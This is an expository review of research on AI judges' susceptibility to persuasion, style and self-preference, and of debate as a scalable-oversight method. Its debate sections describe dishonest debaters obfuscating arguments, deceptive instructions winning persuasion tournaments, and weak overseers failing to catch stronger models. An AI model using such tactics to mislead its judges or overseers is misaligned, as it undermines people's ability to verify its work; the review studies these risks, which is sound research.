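The legal experiment couldn't cleanly separate the effect of better points from the effect of better prose. The two are easier to separate in grading, because a researcher can change the wording of a wrong answer without correcting it.

### Appeals attached to wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive wording raises the grades of wrong mathematics solutions. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, ranging from simple arithmetic to college-level problems, and had GPT-4o write flawed solutions. Fourteen AI judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a short appeal that corrected none of the mistakes.

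The table shows how much each of seven appeals changed the score on average across the six benchmarks. The first column of figures covers the four judges in the main results: two sizes of Qwen 2.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The second covers GPT-4o alone.

| Appeal | What the added text does | Four judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Says the judge has approved similar work before | +3.2% | +1.7% |
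| Reciprocity | Mentions the writer's effort and hopes for a fair return | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity | Says the solution fits the judge's own values | +1.8% | about 0 |
| Authority | Says an expert has checked the solution | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Majority | Says most people agree | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | −1.0% | −1.8% |

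The largest increase was 8%, when the consistency appeal raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on 40 competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Most changes were a few percent, and many were negative. Hwang and colleagues rank the authority appeal second, but it would rank fourth if their averages included the cases in which the score didn't rise. Across all cases, the seven appeals together slightly lowered GPT-4o's scores. Claiming that most people agreed lowered them on all six benchmarks.

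The choice of judge affected the scores much more than the appeals did. On one benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the flawed solutions an average of 4.20 without any appeal, while GPT-4o gave them 2.92.

Larger models weren't reliably less susceptible to persuasive appeals. Appeals raised scores more often with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than with the 8-billion one, and more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini. But this comparison measures only how often scores rose, not how much they rose or fell.

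With the smaller Qwen model as judge, combining the consistency and identity appeals raised scores by 7.8% on average, compared with 2.4% and 1.5% separately. When the same model compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, adding the consistency appeal to one solution in each pair raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, but nearly all the gain came from pairs the model had previously called a tie.

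Warning this judge to ignore persuasion helped against some appeals, including those to consistency, but not against appeals to reciprocity or identity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive text entered the judge's reasoning. Hwang and colleagues tested these instructions with only one judge and one benchmark.

Some of the appeals are also more than style. An expert's check would be a reason to trust a solution, so a judge that accepts a false claim of such a check is relying on false evidence. Flattery and pity give no reason to trust a solution, and they had little effect or lowered the score.

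### Do current models make the same mistake?

All 14 of those judges are now out of date. The closest test on newer models is *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. Each judge decided whether the answer was correct, first without an explanation and then with one that supported the answer. Some explanations were plain, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

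The judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers given without an explanation, 29.7% of those with a plain explanation, and 29.9% of those with a persuasive one. A plausible explanation made the judges more lenient, but persuasive wording did not increase that leniency on average.

Three AI models, two of which were also judges in the experiment, rated how much rhetoric each technique added. The ratings did not correlate with how well the techniques worked. Threats and dense factual detail were at opposite ends of the ratings but reduced rejections by almost the same amount. No technique averaged more than 3 out of 5 for rhetoric, so the experiment is weaker evidence about very forceful writing.

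The content of the explanation mattered. Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when it came with generic text that looked like an explanation but didn't address the question, and much more likely to reject it when the explanation was taken from another question.

Hwang and colleagues added appeals only to wrong solutions, so they couldn't tell whether the judges had become worse at recognising right answers or just more generous. Cai and colleagues tested right answers too, and found that plain explanations reduced wrongful rejections from 23.3% to 12.6%, which kept the fall in overall accuracy below two points. As in the earlier example of the skilled consultant, the judge was easier to persuade whether the answer was right or wrong. A developer who uses the judge to estimate how often a model is right will still get an estimate that is too high.

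The newest judges responded very differently to explanations. GPT-5.4 rejected 35% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 27% when they came with a plain one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions. The open models, all fairly small, were much easier to mislead than most of the commercial ones.

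Persuasive wording can also count against an answer. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that, of nine kinds of bias tested, emotional rewrites and invented citations changed the most verdicts. When an emotional rewrite changed a verdict, the judge turned against the rewritten answer 97% of the time. For invented citations, the figure was 89%.

An AI judge may be right to mark down an answer for an invented citation, since the citation is a false claim. But it's an error to mark down an answer only because it sounds emotional, even though people usually worry that emotional wording will raise the grade. This error would hurt people who write emotionally because they are upset. Similarly, defendants' emotional statements made most of the AI jurors in the earlier experiment harsher.

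### Length, confidence and formatting

AI judges' best-known stylistic bias is a preference for longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges for this bias, including several released in 2026. In every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between answers was about 0.01 or less. They contrast this with research from 2023 that reported that length accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance.

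*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), however, found a length bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tested as judges, although the order of the answers no longer had much effect on their judgments. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues looked at ordinary pairs of answers, in which the longer one may contain more useful detail or just more padding. The effects of detail and padding can cancel out in a correlation, even if padding a particular answer would change its chance of winning.

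The answer key can also hide a length bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined RewardBench, a benchmark whose designers had tried to stop judges from scoring well just by choosing the longer answer. They overcorrected, so the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would therefore score better than chance.

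Chen and colleagues also studied confidence, using scientific claims that may or may not go beyond their evidence. They edited the claims, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At settings where seven AI judges kept their verdict on about 95% of the harmless edits, they changed it on only 32% of the edits that should have changed it.

The judges were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made to sound more certain. Suppose a study suggests that a drug may help older patients. An AI judge is more likely to notice if a writer says the drug may help all patients than if the writer says it definitely helps older ones. A confident writer could therefore often overstate the evidence without losing marks.

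Tests of confident tone can be hard to interpret because making an answer sound more or less confident can also change what it claims. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test in which wrong answers sound certain and right answers sound unsure. A judge that chooses the wrong answer may be favoring its tone, but it may also be responding to the literal meaning, since an answer that calls something "possible" claims less than one that calls it a fact.

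Its cleaner formatting test pairs a wrong answer that has typeset equations and labelled steps with a right answer in plain text. Layout can make a long derivation easier to follow, but it doesn't affect whether the result is correct. Chen and colleagues say earlier research had already found that lists and emphasis affect AI judges' verdicts.

Simple predictors trained to use only the surface form of the answers matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. A judge could therefore agree with people about two-thirds of the time without understanding the answers. This doesn't prove that people voted for appearance, because better answers may also tend to look different.

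### An advantage for résumés written by AI

Evaluators may also favour text that resembles their own, which researchers call self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. For each résumé, a model read everything except the opening summary and wrote a new summary of limited length. The same model then read its summary and the person's in random order and chose the stronger.

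Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often. After Xu and colleagues controlled for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the larger models still chose their own summaries more often than the person's, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time, an advantage of about 400 Elo points on the scale used earlier for advocates.

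Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations to see how this might affect job applicants. Each pool had five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a human-written summary and once with one written by the evaluator. The evaluator picked four of the ten résumés. Résumés with the evaluator's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

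However, the summaries may have differed in substance as well as style. The model had read the whole résumé before writing, so it could mention an achievement the person had left out of their own summary. In the main comparisons, the evaluator saw only the two summaries, so it could reasonably prefer the more informative one.

Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the models to polish the person's summary without changing the experience or qualifications in it. Most evaluators still preferred the polished version, though generally by a smaller margin. The researchers also asked people to compare some of the summaries from the main experiment. The models often chose their own summary even when people thought the human-written one was better. But this check on quality was small, with only three people judging each type of comparison and 30 pairs each.

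The experiment found much weaker evidence that a model favours its own writing over another model's. With the same controls for writing quality, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of two other models by 12 and 15.5 points. Llama 3.3 showed little preference for its own, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's. When Xu and colleagues used people's judgments of quality instead, none of these preferences was statistically significant. Most of the large gap between AI and human summaries may therefore reflect a general preference for AI-written text.

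Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced its gap from 82 points to 61. A majority vote of GPT-4o and two small models with little self-preference reduced it to 30. Replacing the small models with coin tosses would have reduced it to 41, so the result doesn't show that the small models were good judges.

### Is it self-preference or real quality?

A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. Even when its answer is wrong, the model may choose that answer because the question is too hard for it, which would also make it a poor judge of anyone else's answer.

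*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation by replacing the judge's own wrong or inferior answer with a similarly bad one from another model. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 43%, so self-preference could account for at most 19 percentage points.

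Across the experiments they repeated, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared in this way. The remainder was statistically significant in about half the cases and tended to be larger in larger models. These were mostly older models.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges of answers that two other AI judges had scored nearly equally. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers. This makes it less likely that Claude favoured its own arguments in the legal experiment described earlier, though legal arguments may differ from the everyday questions used here. The method also depends on the two AI judges being right that the answers were equally good.

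Self-preference may be even smaller when answers are easy to check. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three AI judges marked short answers to questions about early literacy, and none was meaningfully more lenient towards its own provider's models.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from what the judges rated. Ten recent models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200, then rated one another's choices without knowing which model had made them. Several rated their own choices higher, but the other judges also rated those choices higher. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for this and excluded two judges that hardly told the choices apart. On every criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

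Labels still affected scores. When Chae and colleagues told a judge that a set of choices was its own, it gave an average score of about 4.9 out of 7, compared with about 4.5 when they said that another language model had made the choices. It made no difference whether the label was true. The models wrote no prose, so this experiment can't rule out a preference for familiar prose, but it does suggest that evaluators shouldn't be told who produced the work.

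### Access to the right model

In the résumé experiment, two applicants may have the same experience, but the one who uses the evaluator's own model to polish their summary is more likely to get an interview. This resembles a dispute in which only one side has a lawyer. In some ways it is a clearer case of rewarding presentation than the court trials, because lawyers often helped tenants by finding facts or getting them to turn up, whereas polishing a summary gives the employer no new information about the applicant.

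It also resembles the advantage that financial firms get from knowing the arbitrators. Most applicants don't know which model an employer uses, but a résumé-writing company with thousands of customers could work it out by comparing their results, and then sell an advantage unrelated to its customers' qualifications.

The evidence so far suggests that using any good model matters more than using the right one. DeepSeek's 15.5-point gap over Llama means it would choose its own summary over Llama's about 58% of the time, a far smaller advantage than it had over human writing. If every applicant used AI, most of the advantage in these experiments would probably disappear. Until then, applicants who write their own résumés are most at risk, even if they write them well.

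## Does hearing the other side favour truth over skill?

An evaluator that reads a single answer gets only the case for that answer. Courts deal with this by letting an opponent reply, and researchers have proposed the same for AI judges.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. Each model chooses its own answer instead of defending an assigned one. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true and both models play as well as possible, each should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists this link between debating well and being honest as one of four claims that would have to hold for such training to make a model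 safe.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, a judge asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can now decide by checking one fact, without comparing everything about the two places.

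The same approach could in theory settle questions far beyond the judge's ability. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers up to a billion. She must also say how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half again. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the calculation takes an extremely long time.

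They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two players who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. Part of this gain comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. When the judge still chose among all ten, and any mistake counted as a win for the dishonest player, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

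Both players used the same search method, so neither was more skilled. The theory also assumes that the debaters have similar skill. In the prime-number debate, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false, so if Alice can count primes and Bob can't, her lie may go undetected.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had already made a similar argument about people in 1986. In their model, a decision-maker relies on parties with a stake in the outcome, who can withhold facts but can't lie about them. If the parties' interests conflict strongly enough, one side will want to reveal whatever the other wants to hide, so even a naive decision-maker can reach the decision that full information would support. The result also assumes that both sides know the facts. In the earlier eviction example, a tenant who hasn't noticed that the landlord gave notice a day late can't tell the judge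 about it.

### Arguments too large to check

The main theoretical objection to debate, known as the problem of obfuscated arguments, grew out of experiments with people. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes these experiments, in which Barnes and Christiano had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions. The problem is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some part of the argument is wrong, but be unable to say which.

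Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and each step takes a day to check. An opponent with five days will find the error only about 5% of the time. The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the error is either. If the judge treats an unrefuted argument as true, the false side will usually win.

One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a human to check any part of it. But this gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge only has to look at the one point in dispute.

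Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose changing the debaters' jobs instead:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that support it.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a human can judge.

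In the original form of debate, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. In the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues study, he only has to estimate how likely each part of it is to be true, and Alice has to find a flaw in his estimates. If neither can find a flaw in what the other has said, Bob wins. Suppose Alice has written a program with a bug that neither of them can locate. Bob can give low probabilities to her claims that the parts work, and she won't be able to show that any of his estimates is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without doing much more computation than she does.

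However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by being slightly too pessimistic. Suppose a conclusion follows only if 20 independent claims are all true. The conclusion is 82% likely if Bob gives each claim a probability of 99%, but only 36% likely if he gives each 95%, and few judges could say which estimate was right. Alice therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. For a program, this could mean running enough overlapping tests that doubts about any one of them don't matter much. If she can't find a stable argument, she will lose even when her claim is true. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the current version corrects this.

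Rejecting some true claims may be acceptable in training, where a developer can withhold the reward, but it is less acceptable in a dispute, where rejecting one party's claim means the other wins. The proof also requires an estimator with about as much computing power as the prover, so it doesn't help a party whose advocate is much weaker.

### Debates about a hidden text

Much of the early experimental support for debate came from Khan and colleagues, whose judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. An AI judge got 48% of the questions right without help, 54% after hearing a consultant and 76% after a three-round debate.

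They then tested whether more persuasive debaters would make the judge more or less accurate. They created 20 debaters from four language models, partly by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. In a tournament, each debater played only against other debaters. Debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall Elo rating.

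Next, each debater argued against a copy of itself on a new set of questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. But when the judge heard only one side, from a consultant, it became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

A likely reason is that skilled debaters find better quotations, and the story contains more good quotations for the right answer. This advantage depends on the tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story.

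Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar link between winning and accuracy by changing only the debaters' instructions. They started with 35 sets of instructions in seven families, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. Over 20 generations, they mostly kept the instructions that won the most debates and had a model write new variants of them. With a small model, ratings correlated with judge accuracy on new questions at 0.89.

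That figure comes from a run with only ten questions, and it may be largely due to one family of instructions that the researchers deliberately kept bad for comparison. In a larger run with 100 questions, rational argument led for most of the tournament, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. A judge might still do well when both debaters use deception, because the tricks partly cancel out, but an opponent who didn't use them could be at a disadvantage.

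### A weaker effect on other tasks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. As in the earlier experiment, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a consultant.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, because half of the consultants argue for a false answer and nobody contradicts them. A judge who answers the question alone is a stronger baseline. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate helped all but the weakest judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage. On text questions of this kind, Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate after a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone.

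Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of different strength. Every debater did better when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate when there was an article hidden from the judge, and hardly changed its accuracy otherwise. The debaters gave only opening statements in this test, so the strongest may not have shown their full ability. But the researchers found elsewhere that three rounds of debate were no better than one.

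The difference between the two kinds of task suggests that much of the benefit in Khan and colleagues' experiment came from giving the judge evidence. Lawyers seem to have helped tenants in housing court in much the same way. An AI judge that already has the whole file would gain less this way.

### What happens when one side argues better?

These experiments mostly measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same model. Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy this way, as do Reedi and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro on both sides in their main experiments. A high score therefore shows that the judge can recognise the better case when the advocates are equally good, but not whether it can do so when the worse case has the better advocate. The same is true of courts in the economic model of litigation described earlier.

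Khan and colleagues' ratings allow a rough estimate of how often a stronger debater wins when it is wrong. In debates between copies of their strongest debater, the judge chose the right answer 75.6% of the time. By the Elo formula, being right gave a debater a rating advantage of about 196 points. If weaker debaters get the same advantage, a debater rated 196 points above its opponent should win about 90% of debates when it has the right answer and 50% when it has the wrong one, for an average of about 70%. A debater that beats its opponent more than about 70% of the time should therefore usually win even when it is wrong.

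The real threshold is probably lower, because weaker debaters gained less from being right in the tournament. The threshold comes from the rating formula, and nobody appears to have tested it directly, but gaps of this size between models are realistic. In the legal experiment described earlier, the strongest advocate beat the weakest 73% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 90% with DeepSeek. Those cases were hard appeals with no agreed answer, so their threshold could be quite different.

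In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a different gap, the one in general ability between the judge and the debaters. They measured general ability by models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They had models of varying ability judge debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. More capable judges chose the right answer more often, but the debaters' general ability made no difference to how well they misled the judge.

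This result provides little evidence about debates in which only the dishonest side improves, because each match paired one judge model with one debater model that argued both sides. Replacing the debater with a more capable model improves the side telling the truth as well as the side telling the falsehood.

Engels and colleagues also used the fitted ratings to estimate how well a judge could supervise debaters rated 400 points above it. They estimated a 51.7% success rate, even with intermediate models helping to bridge the gap where that is useful. A judge who guessed would be right in half of all debates, so a judge at 51.7% has learned almost nothing from the debate. Success rates were 9% to 14% in the other three games they studied, in which a weaker model tries to catch a stronger one misbehaving, but random players almost never win those games.

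### Do models argue better for what they believe?

A debater's skill may also depend on which side it has to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with 145 questions that have no agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times in different wordings, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. The models then debated one another, each arguing both sides, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winners.

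All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, and they were also more persuasive on that side when nobody opposed them. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it generally found those against the model's belief clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may produce more elaborate arguments. Clearer writing doesn't seem to explain why the models did better when arguing for what they believed.

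The debaters may have won because the judge shared their beliefs. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same position about 85% of the time, regardless of who defended it. If the debaters usually believed what the judge already favoured, they would win more often when defending their beliefs, even without arguing any better. Irving and colleagues had worried about a similar problem with human judges, who might hold false beliefs that no argument could change.

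Carro and colleagues see their result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But arguing for what one believes favours the right answer only when the belief is true. Two copies of a model will usually share misconceptions. On a question the model gets wrong, the copy defending the right answer must argue against its own belief, and perhaps the judge's too.

Some of Kenton and colleagues' results fit this concern. They separated debates by whether the debater model would have answered correctly on its own. Judges were less accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although those questions may also have been harder for the judges. Still, judges were far better at rejecting a model's wrong answer after a debate than after hearing the model defend it unopposed. They also rejected a few more of its right answers after a debate.

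Speaking order can also give one side an advantage. When Carro and colleagues' debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. If both sides speak at the same time, neither gets the last word. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two formats. But if the first and second speakers are right equally often, a format can favour one of them without changing average accuracy.

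### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the clearest account so far of when an opponent helps. In the experiment, a model called the proposer solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether the solution was right and argued for that view. A weaker model judged solutions after hearing both sides and, for comparison, after hearing only the proposer's defence.

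They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so the critic couldn't help just by quoting text the judge couldn't see. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score.

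The table compares each judge's performance without and with a critic. The checking rates come from transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. The last column shows wrong solutions the judge accepted, as a share of all solutions it assessed.

| Debaters and judge | Problems | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked the solution itself | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
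| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% | 13.3% → 14.9% |

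The critic helped in the first three pairings. The changes in the other two were small and not statistically significant, and the experiment was large enough that a true gain of more than about three to five points is unlikely in either. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, so it had little to add. Those judges also did less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion to summarise.

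The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but the critic made no difference in two of the pairings, so being better at checking wasn't enough.

One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help. The task was to build a tree, a branching network of points, with a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposer's program accepted totals that were too small to be possible. Without a critic, the judge tried only the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. When a critic explained how to calculate the smallest possible total, the judge recalculated it, made up its own test case and found the error.

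By contrast, the gpt-oss judge dismissed a similar criticism. The critic had correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence. The critic had found the decisive point, but that didn't help because the judge never checked the code.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In both failures, the critic lacked an advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't show whether either problem alone would have cancelled the benefit. Another AI model labelled the judges' behaviour, and no person checked its labels.

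### Why judges accepted fewer wrong solutions

The gains came largely from rejecting wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues also had judges assess the solutions without any defence or criticism, which helps to separate the effects of the two sides. Opus 4.5 accepted wrong solutions in 16.0% of all cases when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence raised this to 27.7%, and adding the critic lowered it to 18.5%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 13.3%, 18.3% and 8.3%, in the same order.

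The defence also reduced how often Opus 4.5 rejected right solutions, from 21.0% of all cases to 2.5%, and the rate stayed low when the critic was added. Many of the rejections without the defence happened because the judge had worked out the wrong rule for the puzzle. Hearing the proposer alone made the judge more willing to accept any solution, right or wrong, much as plausible explanations did in the grading experiments. The critic gave the judge specific reasons to reject the wrong solutions, and the judge still accepted the right ones.

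Judges still accepted many wrong solutions even with a critic. The shares in the table make these errors look rarer than they are, because the proposers were wrong on only a minority of problems. Among wrong solutions alone, the acceptance rate fell from about 61% without a critic to 33% with one for the larger Qwen judge, from 49% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 70% to 47% for Opus 4.5.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Giving the judge only the solution and that statement worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals, and in the successful pairings the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The researchers tried replacing the critic with a second defender in two pairings, which didn't significantly help one judge and made the other worse. The benefit came from having an independent check, which a developer can get without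 running a long debate.

A critic also helps a better judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pairing with a copy of the debater model, the critic's benefit fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Simplifying the instructions as well reduced it to 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The benefit shrank because the judge scored higher without a critic, while its score with one hardly changed.

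The critic in this experiment could agree with the proposer, and usually did when the solution was right. An opposing lawyer must attack the other side's case, right or wrong. We don't know how well these judges would have resisted a skilled critic whose job was to make a right solution look wrong. A few critics did this by accident. One worked out the correct rule for a puzzle but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7, and kept its objection even after the proposer quoted the line.

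The proposer and critic were also equally capable. In a real dispute, a company might use a strong model while a customer replies with a much weaker one. If the customer's model is no better than the judge at finding errors in the company's case, its reply may help the judge as little as the critics did in the two unsuccessful pairings.

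## Are human judges harder to sway than AI judges?

An AI judge that favours the better advocate could still be an improvement if human judges do so even more. Most of the experiments described so far had only AI judges, so they can't show which kind of judge is easier to sway. Suttle and Lillis's experiment included two law graduates, but they rated arguments and didn't decide any cases.

The ideal experiment would give people and models the same disputes, change the advocates, and compare how often each group's verdicts change. Two experiments from 2026 come fairly close.

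### Rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent person whom many readers of the story had suspected. Each side laid out helpful facts, made its argument and then replied to the other. The judges read only the debate.

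The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and reply, using one of four rhetorical treatments:

- **Anchoring** keeps returning to one fact from the opening and measures all later evidence against it.
- **Fallacies** are flawed steps in reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- **Jargon** describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language.
- **Verbosity** makes the argument longer by adding another supporting reason.

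Each story had one untreated debate and 16 treated ones (four treatments, applied to either side, in two versions each), for a total of 68 debates across all stories. The 369 participants judged one debate each and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the votes when it had the treatment and 49.7% when its opponent did. On average, treatment shifted judgments by 8.6 percentage points towards the treated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. That is a persuadability of about 0.09 on the scale used earlier.

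The estimates for the four treatments ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually significant. Verbosity had the largest estimate, but it also gave the judge an extra relevant reason with supporting facts. Jargon is a cleaner test of presentation because it added no evidence, but its true effect could be anywhere from −4 to 18 points. So the experiment shows that these rewrites swayed people, but it doesn't show that wording alone swayed them.

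It may also exaggerate how well the treatments would work in a live debate. The untreated side's turns stayed the same, so that side could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon.

The treatments didn't lower average accuracy, because they helped the right side as often as the wrong one. Participants named the culprit about 51% of the time with or without the treatments, which is no better than guessing. They evidently found the merits hard to judge, and an advocate's skill matters most in such cases.

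Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. In the untreated debates, 71% of participants chose the side that spoke first. Liu and colleagues treat this as a position bias, but each story had a fixed speaking order, so the first speaker may have had the more convincing suspect in some of the four stories.

Only 88 of the 297 people who judged a treated debate correctly identified the treated side afterwards. They had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the rhetoric may have made them harder to sway, but people may also be quicker to call a side biased once they have voted against it.

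### How models judged the same debates

Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues had six AI judges decide every debate. They kept a treated debate only if at least one judge moved towards the treated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. They had planned to compare people with models, but dropped this as less central to the paper.

The models' published verdicts allow a rough comparison with people's. On the same measure, the treatments shifted the six models' verdicts by about 25 points, nearly three times as much as they shifted people's.

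But the selection rule required at least one of the six AI judges to switch in every debate, which guaranteed an average shift of at least a sixth, or about 17 percentage points. People judged the debates after this selection, so the rule set no minimum for their shift. It may still have raised the human figure somewhat, if people and models respond to similar things.

The six models also differed greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted by about 6 points and GPT-5.4 by about 36. The selection rule could only have raised Gemini's figure, so Gemini was probably about as hard to sway as the participants, or harder. GPT-5.4 looks much easier to sway, but the selection rule may account for part of its figure, because a debate qualified if GPT-5.4 switched. Each model judged each debate only once, so some switches may also be random variation.

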